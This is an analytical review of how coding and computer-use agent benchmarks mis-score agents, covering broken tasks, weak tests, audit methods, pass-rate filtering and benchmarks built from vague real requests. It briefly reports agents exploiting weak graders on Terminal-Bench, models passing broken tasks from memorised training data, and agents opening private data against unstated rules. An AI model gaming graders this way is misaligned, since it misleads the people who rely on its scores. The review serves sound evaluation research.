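Reviewers who look for broken tasks usually start with the ones agents fail, because a failure leaves something to investigate, such as an error in the test log. When a wrong solution passes, nobody has an obvious reason to read the patch. These reviewers therefore find many tests that reject correct solutions but few that accept wrong ones, so nearly every correction they make raises the score.

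Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 60. Six of the passes are faulty work that weak tests missed, and 20 of the 40 failures come from broken tasks.

| What the reviewers correct | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Remove the broken tasks among the failures | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Also count the wrong passes as failures | 54 / 80 | 67.5% |

Checking the passes removes half of the 15-point gain. The last row assumes that someone strengthens the six weak tests. If the builders deleted those six tasks instead, the score would be 54/74, or 73%, because they would also delete six of the agent's mistakes.

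Write N for the number of tasks, P for the passes, F for the wrong passes and B for the failures caused by broken tasks. The fully corrected score is (P − F)/(N − B), which equals the raw score P/N when

F/P = B/N.

In the example, F/P is 10% and B/N is 20%, so the raw score is too low. If 12 of the 60 passes were wrong, both ratios would be 20% and the raw score of 60% would happen to be correct. A team that checked only failures would then replace it with a score 15 points too high.

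Starting with failures is still an efficient way to find faults. In the original example, reviewers find 20 faults in 40 failed tasks, but only about four in 40 passed tasks. A random sample of 40 tasks would contain fewer faults than the 40 failed tasks, with about eight broken failures and two or three wrong passes, but it would let the builders estimate both corrections.

### OpenAI's audits of 2026

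OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests demanded unstated details of the implementation, in 18.8% they checked functionality the issue didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. The tests in the 18.8% group, which OpenAI called "wide", also reject reasonable work, although "wide" sounds like a name for weak tests.

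The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks in Verified, which OpenAI did not audit. Overly strict tests are probably rarer there, since o3 reliably passed those tasks, but weak tests could be at least as common.

How much a score would change without the faulty tasks also depends on how many of them the system passed. The system with the best published score at the time got 80.9%. Without the 82 or so faulty tasks, it would score 97% if it had failed all of them and 77% if it had passed all of them.

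In July, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, where the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

This time OpenAI counted weak tests as a fault. Weak tests were the engineers' most common label for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found them in about 30, or 4.1%. The true number is probably higher, because neither group checked the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, which suggests that the filter picked out fairly clear cases and may have missed subtler ones.

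An informal audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, gives a different impression of Pro, because the most common fault it found in the tests was leniency. For example, one task from NodeBB, a forum program, asks for registration with only an invitation token and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so they never check the main request. Although the audit relied heavily on one model's judgment and doesn't give a rate to compare with OpenAI's 4% to 9%, it didn't select tasks because agents had failed them.

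Dan and colleagues used both approaches in the last round of revising Pro. One audit compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, whether or not agents had failed the task. The other examined failed runs from four agent setups. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks. Engineers repaired 68, discarded 89, and left 43 (about a fifth) unchanged.

The same limitation affects audits of computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 10.7% to be successes that the grader had rejected and 4.7% to be failures caused by broken tasks. For an agent with a raw score of 60%, these rates would imply a corrected score of about 65.5%. But Dong and colleagues note that they cannot estimate how many passes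 were wrong, because they sampled none.

### Finding the wrong passes

*SWE-ABS* focused on patches that had passed. It used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests did not reach, then to write plausible but faulty patches and add tests to catch them. On Verified, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and all 30 entries changed rank. The leading entry dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

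Some of the new tests were unfair too. *SWE-ABS* inspected them and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details specific to the developers' fix. Its final results use corrected versions of these tests. If the 53 tasks were left as they were, 1,683 patches, or 15%, would still be rejected.

Their main example is also debatable. It comes from a Django issue about changing how the program passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number, and rejects 25 patches that don't convert it to text. The developers' fix converts it, but the issue as summarised doesn't mention such passwords. Most rejections seem easier to defend, though. The researchers read 100 rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

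The number of wrong passes researchers find depends on how thoroughly they check. UTBoost, an earlier method for adding tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or 1%. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agents' patches that passed Verified's tests. Maintainers can also turn down working code, for example because of poor style, so this share is not an estimate of wrong passes.

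*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two AI models compared each requirement in the tests with the issue. A test was confirmed as too strict only if an agent wrote a reasonable alternative fix that the test rejected. A passing patch was confirmed as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed it breaking something that had worked before.

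Starting with failed tasks helps reviewers find tests that reject correct fixes, but a task's pass rate is little help in finding tests that accept wrong ones. In a sample of 512 tasks, a small model failed all eight attempts on 77. Of those 77, 74% had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved some of the time. Wrong patches made up 26% of all passing patches on the audited tasks, and the share stayed between 19% and 36% whether the model passed a task once or eight times.

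The 26% estimate could be too high or too low. Two of the researchers each checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches and agreed with 10 and 12 of the verdicts, which would lower the estimate to between 17% and 21%. But the true figure could also be higher, because the models' verdicts on another 37% of the passing patches were inconclusive, and the script requirement misses incomplete fixes that don't break anything.

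Low pass rates were also a poor way to find tasks with weak graders in Terminal-Bench. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues report that agents passed 41% of the time on tasks that reviewers had rejected because agents could exploit the grader, compared with 17% on tasks rejected as ambiguous.

Builders can also test a grader by giving it an incomplete solution, which works just as well on tasks that every agent fails. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of changes from the reference solutions in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten checks. For 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks. Some of the removed blocks may have been unnecessary, so a person should look at each case.

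A rough calculation for Verified resembles the example with 100 tasks. Leading entries average about 74%, and would average about 88% without the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as too strict. If 20% of the remaining passes are wrong, the share that *SWE-ABS* found across the benchmark, the average falls to

88% × 0.8 = 70.4%.

After both corrections, the average is close to the raw score. This is a crude estimate that assumes the two studies' sets of 30 leading entries are comparable, and that wrong passes are as common on the remaining tasks as on the flagged ones. Some flagged tasks are probably sound but hard, so discarding them all makes the corrected scores too high. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, which would make the last score too low. But the 88% is clearly a poor estimate of how often these agents write correct fixes, even if every flagged task is broken.

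### When the auditor can see who failed

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit and applies it to 168 benchmarks. An AI agent reads a task's instruction, environment and grader and rates any problems it finds. A major issue makes the task almost impossible to complete without more information. A minor issue is a gap that a competent developer could fill with some work, although some would choose another reasonable interpretation and fail. The agent should not flag a task that is clear but difficult.

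The tool found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rates range from 13% for mathematics to 42% for safety. Many of the benchmarks are sets of questions rather than agent tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, the tool flagged just 21 tasks for major issues and 36 for minor ones.

The auditor produced those figures by reading only the tasks. In a second mode, it also reads agents' recorded attempts and the test results. Wang and colleagues used this mode to recalculate leaderboards and report that excluding tasks with issues raised average scores by 9.9% on Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows the leading entry on each benchmark.

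| Benchmark | Public score | Without major issues | Without major or minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

On Verified, more than half of the leader's gain comes from excluding tasks with only minor issues. By definition, competent developers could complete at least some of these tasks. Excluding them may remove unfair tests, but it may also remove tasks that an agent could solve by studying the code until the intended solution becomes clear.

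Excluding tasks raised average scores on all five benchmarks for which Wang and colleagues had results for individual tasks, so the excluded tasks were mostly ones that agents failed. This suggests that weak tests, which the tool counts as a grader fault, were not the main problem among them. Agents would probably have passed many tasks with weak tests, and excluding those would have lowered scores or left them roughly unchanged.

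The coding system TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code appears in both *SWE-ABS* and this audit, with the same public score of 78.8% on Verified. Stronger tests lower its score to 62.2%, while excluding every flagged task raises it to 90.3%. The patches are the same, so the 28-point difference comes entirely from which grading errors the researchers looked for and how they corrected them.

The exclusions also changed rankings. On Verified, the top three entries kept their order, but one entry rose from 15th place to seventh and another fell from fifth to 13th. The recalculated scores of the entries in fourth to 15th place were only 0.8 points apart, a difference of three or four tasks, so a small difference in score could move an entry several places.

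An auditor that knows an agent failed may be too ready to blame the task. The auditor flagged only 57 tasks on Verified when it read the tasks alone, and more when it could see the attempts. Those exclusions raised the leader's score from 79.2% to 90.8%, so they must have covered at least 64 tasks, even if the leader had failed all of them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the flags merely followed the agent's failures. If so, the extra major flags should fall almost entirely on failed tasks. But on most of the benchmarks they compared, the share of passed tasks that the auditor flagged was about the same or higher when it could see the agent's attempts.

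That is evidence that the auditor does more than excuse failures, but it doesn't show that the auditor treats passes and failures alike. Suppose it wrongly flagged 10% of the sound tasks an agent passed and 30% of the sound tasks it failed. It would still flag many passed tasks, but the exclusions would remove too many hard ones. Comparing flag rates can't show whether the auditor is biased in this way, because broken tasks cause failures, so an accurate auditor should also flag failed tasks more often.

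Wang and colleagues could test this better by giving the auditor the same attempts without the test results and seeing whether the flags changed. Zhang and colleagues did not show pass rates to the models they used to judge strict tests, so access to pass rates can't explain why the flags were concentrated on unsolved tasks.

Human checks support the major flags more than the minor ones. Reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 major issues that the auditor found in Verified when it had access to the attempts. They fully agreed with 63% of 30 minor issues that it found across 12 benchmarks without that access. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate a score by selectively excluding flagged tasks, so they published every finding with its evidence instead of a cleaned leaderboard.

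### Selecting tasks by pass rate

Some builders skip the diagnosis and select tasks by how often models solve them. This is common for training sets, because a model that learns by trial and error gets no useful signal from a task it always passes or always fails. The same rule would seriously bias a benchmark.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, ran models on each candidate task between 3 and 12 times and dropped those the models always or never solved. In SWE-Gym, the models solved 1,068 of 2,438 tasks at least once, so the rule removed the other 1,370, or 56%. Song and colleagues also dropped the roughly 5% of successful solutions that took more than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, because they strained computer memory.

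With only a few attempts per task, a filter can easily misclassify a hard task as impossible. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will fail three attempts in a row 73% of the time and 12 in a row 28% of the time. Whether a task passes the filter then depends partly on luck and partly on how many attempts the builders ran.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, set a stricter rule for tasks that require an agent to coordinate many tools. They made four versions of each task with increasing amounts of data and had DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt each version eight times. They kept a task only if the pass rate was above 0% and below 80% on every version, which left 215 tasks.

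A task was kept only if the model passed between one and six of eight attempts on each of the task's four versions. If the model has a 50% chance of passing each attempt, a task is kept about 85% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it is kept only about 11% of the time. Li and colleagues had already confirmed that a reference solution passed each task, so requiring at least one pass on each version would remove many tasks that are solvable but too hard for that model.

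Zhang and colleagues tried a pass-rate filter on their sample of 512 tasks, replacing the 77 that their small model never solved with tasks it sometimes solved. This made the set easier, raising the model's average pass rate from 48.3% to 56.8%. Of the 77 tasks removed, 57 had strict tests that the researchers could not make fair by adding to the issue, but the other 20 were sound or repairable. The filter also kept 97 tasks with unfair tests because the model had passed them at least once.

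In that study, models trained on the filtered set did no better than models trained on the original tasks. Training on a set of the same size and difficulty that the researchers had audited for strict tests raised scores by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro. The full audited collection contains 1,087 tasks, including 138 that the small model never solved and that a pass-rate filter would have removed.

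Benchmark builders often prefer tasks that agents usually fail, because easy tasks no longer separate leading models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) drew the 82 tasks of *Harbor-Index* from many benchmarks, keeping only candidates that agents had solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. This rule raises the share of broken tasks. If 20 of 100 candidates are broken and never solved, and 24 of the 80 sound ones are hard enough to qualify, the broken share rises from 20% to about 45%. Tasks selected this way need an audit afterwards, and the Harbor team audited and repaired its selection. The rule may also remove tasks with weak tests, since agents tend to pass those more often.

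Removing easy tasks changes what a score measures, even if every task is sound. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of work with office documents, removed tasks that all three models in a panel had solved. It then ran two other models on 102 of the removed tasks to check whether the filter was unfair to the panel. These two models solved 92% and 95% of the removed tasks, compared with 59% and 50% of the tasks in the benchmark. The panel's results were therefore a good guide to which tasks are easy for other models, but scores on the remaining tasks are a poor measure of how much of the original work a model can do.

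### Requiring an earlier solution

A milder rule keeps a task only if some person or model has solved it. This guarantees that the grader accepts at least one answer, but if the solver must be a model, the rule limits the benchmark to tasks that models can already solve.

Suppose today's models can solve 700 of 1,000 sound tasks between them, and the benchmark's builders keep only those 700. One of these models solves 500 of them. A later model also solves 500 of them, plus 200 of the 300 discarded tasks. The later model would lead by 70% to 50% on the full set, but both models score 71% on the kept tasks. In practice, a better model would usually improve on both groups of tasks, but the benchmark would still not measure its gains on tasks that no earlier model could solve.

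The rule would have removed all 125 Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent had passed honestly, including the 78 that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues kept as tasks that might be truly difficult. Their evidence for many of these is thin, since 53 had only one recorded run of the task author's solution. But accepting that solution as evidence that a task can be solved avoids limiting the benchmark to tasks that current agents can pass.

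Requiring a person to solve each task raises the difficulty limit to what that person can do in the time available, which can still exclude many sound tasks. Skilled professionals failed about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, so builders who gave each task to one person for one attempt could lose a large share of such tasks.

A task can also be flawed even if a model has solved it before. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible, apparently helped by what it had seen in training. Those passes account for 6.2 points on the benchmark. A rule requiring one earlier success would keep all 31 tasks, and an audit of GPT-5.2's failures would miss them.

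Requiring models from several companies to pass each task wouldn't necessarily screen out broken ones, because models that have all seen the same public code can all pass a broken task from memory. OpenAI tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks.

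## How clear tasks differ from ordinary work

People at work often ask for things without giving all the details. One developer at Meta told a coding assistant that a search filter was "not working properly" and asked it to check another file and make the filter work the same way. *REAP* quotes the request as typical of what developers type. A benchmark that keeps only complete instructions leaves out much of this kind of work, even if its tasks are as hard as those it discards. The omission is more serious if the discarded tasks tested an agent's ability to work from incomplete instructions than if they tested only its luck in guessing what the grader wanted.

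### Gaps that a worker can fill

A worker can often fill a gap in the instructions by reading the surrounding material, following convention or asking someone. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from clear tasks to find out which details agents could do without. One task is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and put the results in a payroll spreadsheet. The shortened version doesn't mention the calculation, but it still names both files and specifies a column headed "Total Earnings", so most office workers would know what to do.

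Another task is to give the header cells of a spreadsheet a sky-blue background, with the colour code `#87CEEB`. In the shortened version, the instruction is only to change the background colour. A worker would ask which colour to use, while an agent with nobody to ask has to guess.

Some deletions leave a request that still seems complete. If "find all users between the ages of 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that follows the request exactly will fail a grader that expects the age limit. Pu and colleagues screened out such cases because the deletion had created a different task.

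Whether a requirement is hidden depends on what the solver can access. In the scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` setting, a contributor could have asked about the warning text in the developers' discussion, while the agent could only guess it. OpenAI makes the same point about SWE-bench Pro. People wrote its issues and tests to collaborate, "often through long back-and-forths between maintainers and contributors", and the issues don't always match the tests without those exchanges.

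The original work was therefore vague at first and became clear as people discussed it. A benchmark makes the job harder than it was if it gives the agent only the first message, and easier if its instruction includes the final decisions.

### Whether vague tasks measure anything useful

The best argument for keeping vague tasks is that working out what someone wants is part of the job. If a developer needs every requirement spelled out, someone else has to do that work first. On a benchmark of complete instructions, the issue's author or the benchmark's builders have already done it, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent can. Two agents may do equally well on clear tasks even though one of them regularly misreads ordinary requests.

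The best argument for discarding unclear tasks is that a fixed hidden test doesn't measure how well an agent handles them. If a task omits the header colour, a good worker asks for it, or picks a sensible blue and mentions the choice. A test that accepts only `#87CEEB` would fail both responses and pass an agent that had seen the answer in training. Discarding that task therefore loses no information about the agent's judgement.

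Each argument is right about some tasks. If the answer is in the code, a fixed test can measure whether the agent found it, so the task is worth keeping. If only another person knows the answer, or if several answers would be acceptable, the test mostly rewards guessing. So the disagreement is largely about how many discarded tasks belong to each group.

Under OpenAI's rules for SWE-bench Verified, an issue with gaps but one sensible interpretation scored 1 and could stay, while an issue with no clear definition of success scored 2 and had to be removed. But a single reviewer who didn't know a project's conventions could give a 2 to an issue that the code would have clarified. Nobody has published a count of how often this happened.

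### Experiments that remove information

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the work the same and changes only the information given to the agent. It adapts 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs, from two earlier benchmarks. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the rules are either ambiguous or missing.

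They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. Each combination attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. The grader always applied the requirements of the complete version, and a run succeeded only if the agent both finished the work and obeyed the rules.

| Version | Finished the work | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
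| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows how much a hidden demand can affect a score. When the instructions left out the rules, agents finished the work about as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke at least one of the missing rules. The agents scored zero, but would have scored 77.5% if the grader had ignored those rules.

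Some of those failures may still reflect poor judgement. The rules cover, for example, which private data an agent may open, and a careful worker might avoid some of it without being told. However, the tasks also include tools that tempt agents to break the rules. In the ambiguous version of a scheduling task, the instructions forbid clearly secret material, but the tools for reading user profiles are described as a resource for the job.

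When the goal was unclear, most agents didn't finish. One incomplete version of a task names a file but doesn't say that the user wants its lines counted, and even a skilled agent couldn't reliably guess that. Agents could ask but got no reply, so stopping to ask usually meant failing.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by giving each run that asked a question the same system's average result on the complete version. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the rules were missing, because agents seldom asked about rules when nothing in the request suggested there were any. The estimate assumes that a reply would supply everything that was missing, so it is probably too high.

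The incomplete versions also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete ones, with averages of 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 24.8%. Crediting the runs that asked questions did not change this order, so the GPT models' low ranking wasn't due simply to a penalty for asking.

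This is good evidence that rankings on clear tasks may not hold for vague ones. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek V4 Flash understands vague requests better, because the grader still required details that agents could not know. Some of its lead may come from guesses that happened to match the original instructions.

### Which missing details agents can infer

Pu and colleagues tried to separate details that agents can infer from those they can't. They made 285 shortened tasks by deleting details from tasks in three benchmarks, then ran agents on each one several times. They called a deletion critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the agent succeeded every time.

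The table shows their results for 100 shortened tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each figure is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts. The models date from late 2025, so the percentages no longer reflect what agents can do, but the comparison is still useful.

| Deletion | GPT-5.2: original | GPT-5.2: shortened | GPT-5.2: could ask | Sonnet 4.5: original | Sonnet 4.5: shortened | Sonnet 4.5: could ask |
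|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (31) | 72% | 0% | 71% | 96% | 45% | 48% |
| Divergent (34) | 84% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| Benign (35) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 scored exactly 0% and 100% on the shortened tasks, which suggests that its own runs determined the labels. If so, those scores show nothing new about GPT-5.2, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more informative. Sonnet solved 45% of the tasks with critical deletions, whether by inference, luck or memory, so one capable model may be able to solve a task without a detail that another needs.

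GPT-5.2 recovered almost completely when it could question a simulated user who knew the deleted details, so missing information explains nearly all of its failures on critical deletions. It asked questions in 81% of its runs on the shortened SWE-bench Pro tasks, while Sonnet asked in only 11% and gained almost nothing. A benchmark of clear tasks could not reveal this weakness in Sonnet, because it would give Sonnet no reason to ask.

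Pu and colleagues also deleted details from tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where agents do office and programming work. The average success rate across models fell from 66% to 30%, and asking questions raised it only to 37%. These tasks were hard for the agents even with complete instructions. When a task is both hard and vague, supplying the missing details may not be enough.

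Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether omitting a detail hurts agents more than stating it vaguely. In AM-Bench, agents did worse when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. On TheAgentCompany, replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" lowered the success rate to 19.2%, compared with 29.6% for deleting it. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase can lead an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail may be easier to notice. The two studies used different wording for their vague versions, so neither result necessarily applies to natural requests.

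Pu and colleagues' proportions don't show how common each kind of gap is in ordinary work. On TheAgentCompany, 146 of 233 deletions were critical and only 15 were benign, but the researchers had favoured deleting details that a language model rated as important and hard to guess. They also chose tasks that agents could already do well. For SWE-bench Pro, they dropped tasks with fewer than three fail-to-pass tests, which left 417 of 731, and then kept 100 that all three of their reference models had solved. The results therefore provide little evidence about the hard tasks that a clarity filter may be removing.

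### When people grade the result

AM-Bench and LHAW mostly keep the original requirements as a fixed standard, so strict grading causes some of the losses they measure. Human graders can accept any good answer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared models' work with that of other professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The standard tasks come with full context, but for one experiment the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what format to use.

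GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions and had particular trouble working out the context. A worker can find data in an attached file without being told where it is, but can't work out a missing colour code, so this experiment is closer to ordinary vagueness. It suggests that the model's performance had depended partly on clear instructions. But it covers only one model from 2025. If the graders compared GPT-5's work with deliverables that people had produced from the full instructions, some of the decline may also reflect preferences that GPT-5 couldn't have known.

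More recent models still have trouble with short requests. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, which gives agents 100 everyday tasks in workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, receipts and spreadsheets. In results from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 61.4%. These results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from vagueness, because nobody ran the same tasks with complete instructions.

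In about half of the failures on ShellBench, the agent left something out of its answer. In 87% of those cases, it had already found the information but didn't recognise that the user would want it. Listing the required details in the instructions would probably have prevented some of these failures, but the task would then no longer have tested whether the agent could tell which details mattered.

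All the experiments that vary the instructions start with a clear task and remove information. They show that incomplete instructions can lower scores a great deal even when the underlying work stays the same, and that agents differ in how well they cope, but not that the tasks discarded from SWE-bench measured this ability. A detail that a researcher deletes always has a known right answer, whereas a real issue may be vague because nobody has decided on the answer yet. When the scikit-learn user reported the ignored setting, there was no correct warning text to find. An agent working on such an issue needs to propose a decision and get someone to agree, which none of these experiments tests.

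### Standards that the instructions don't mention

Even a clearly written issue leaves out much of what a project expects from a contribution. Maintainers want code that follows the project's style, fits its design and doesn't do more than necessary. Contributors can learn most of this by reading the repository, but SWE-bench's tests check only how the program behaves.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how much difference this makes. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so an agent whose patches were approved 34% of the time would score 50%.

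After this adjustment, the agents' scores were 24 points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could catch. Others worked but were rejected for poor code quality, based on unstated standards that neither a clear issue nor a fair behavioural test would cover.

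The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because each had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally receive comments and revise the patch. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't treat the results as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

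The original SWE-bench also graded patches with tests that don't check whether code is easy to maintain, so filtering didn't create this gap and restoring the discarded tasks wouldn't close it. The study shows that a clear, sound task can still be unlike real work, but it doesn't show that the discarded tasks were more realistic.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would accept. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, most failed patches on flagged tasks passed looser tests, but the two results are compatible because maintainers can reject a patch that fixes the bug if it has other problems. METR's sample is also small, so the true share of issues where the tests reject an acceptable patch could plausibly be as high as 19%.

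The gap may be wider for larger pieces of work. In an earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR staff reviewed 15 of the model's patches, judged that none was ready to merge, and estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish each one. The human fixes for those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. A larger change gives a contributor more chances to miss one of the project's standards, but the two studies also used different models and reviewers, so size may not have caused the difference.

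### Work that is clear but still hard

Removing vague or interactive work doesn't necessarily make a benchmark easy. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. They bought 550 projects from freelancers, and the finished benchmark contains 240.

The selection rules removed several kinds of ordinary work:

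- jobs that require contact with a client or work in a team, such as tutoring
- open-ended contracts with no single finished product
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking
- work on a client's live services, such as testing a website
- products that reviewers could not view in a web browser, such as desktop applications

Of the 64 categories on the freelance marketplace Upwork, 43 were eligible and 23 appear in the final set. The freelancer who did each job also supplied the written brief and answered the researchers' questions about missing material. The agents therefore start with information that the freelancer may have had to get from the client, and their standard prompt prohibits them from asking questions.

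Despite these rules, the projects took people 28.9 hours on average, about as long as jobs in a random sample from Upwork. The selection made the work more self-contained but not quicker, so a set of tasks can become less realistic in one respect without becoming easier.

The rule excluding content writing probably made the benchmark harder. Mazeika and colleagues excluded these projects because AI systems could already do many of them. Writing is a common kind of remote work, so without it, a low score is a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI can do.

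In October 2025, the best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates that update to July 2026 and gives the figure as 16.1%. The briefs contain enough information for a professional to do the job, so most of the remaining failures are probably because the work is difficult.

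Upwork made the opposite choice for its own test of agents, selecting over 300 simple, well-defined projects in which agents had a reasonable chance of success. It deliberately left out open-ended and highly complex jobs, although it describes these as typical of "the vast majority of work" on its platform. Because this selection removed both difficulty and vagueness, a success rate on these projects is weak evidence of how agents would perform on the jobs that most clients post.

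Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents benchmarks. They expect AI systems that score higher on all three to be more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job. GDPval, for example, leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

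These exclusions differ from the removal of broken tasks. A task that requires talking with a client may have a clear purpose and a good standard for success, but the builders left it out because their test had no client. The Remote Labor Index shows that a benchmark with these exclusions can remain very hard. However, nobody ran agents on the excluded work, so we can't tell from the scores whether it would have been even harder.

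### Real requests that tests cannot grade

*REAP* provides the best record of how testing narrows a sample of real requests, because its builders at Meta started with what developers had typed to a coding assistant. They took requests that had led to an accepted code change and used automated tests to grade new attempts at the same work. Tens of thousands of code changes yielded a benchmark of 132 tasks, called Harvest.

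A language model sorted the requests into 17 types and discarded those it labeled untestable. These included requests to explain code, change only documentation or adjust only the appearance of a page. A developer who asks what a function does can easily judge whether the answer helps, but a test that runs the code can't check the explanation.

The builders also dropped every request that took more than one message. This made the remaining tasks easier to reproduce but removed the conversations in which developers corrected the assistant or explained what they meant. Requests that never led to an accepted change were missing from the start, including any that the assistant misunderstood so badly that the developer gave up. The selection therefore favours requests that worked on the first try, and the builders acknowledge that Harvest is probably skewed towards "cleaner, better-specified tasks".

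The model that sorted the requests also made mistakes. Two researchers checked 100 of its decisions and found that 10 of the 50 requests it had rejected were testable, while 3 of the 50 it had accepted were not. One rejected request was "Can you add some logs", which the model had classified as an investigation instead of a code change.

The share of testable requests that the model wrongly rejected depends on how many requests it rejected overall, which the builders don't report. At the same error rates, it would have lost about 18% of the testable requests if it rejected half of all requests, and about 46% if it rejected 80%. The builders argue that these mistakes shrink the benchmark slightly and leave the scores reliable. But several of the wrongly rejected requests were brief or informal, so the remaining requests may be tidier than average.

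Later steps removed some kinds of work more than others. Deleting unused code rarely makes a failing test pass, so few such tasks have a usable test. When the builders compared two versions of their process, the one they adopted kept all the fixes for types, builds and code-style checks that the other had found, but only about 60% of the dead-code tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues' collection of tasks from public repositories lost far more candidates to its test requirement than to its clarity check, and Harvest shows what kinds of work such a requirement removes.

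The remaining tasks are still less tidy than typical bug reports. Most of the 132 requests have at least one feature that issue-based benchmarks rarely include, such as internal vocabulary, references to earlier changes or instructions to copy an existing pattern. One developer asked for a new type wherever a certain name appeared, and told the agent to find the places by searching for two existing examples. The request makes little sense by itself, but someone with access to the code can work out what it means.

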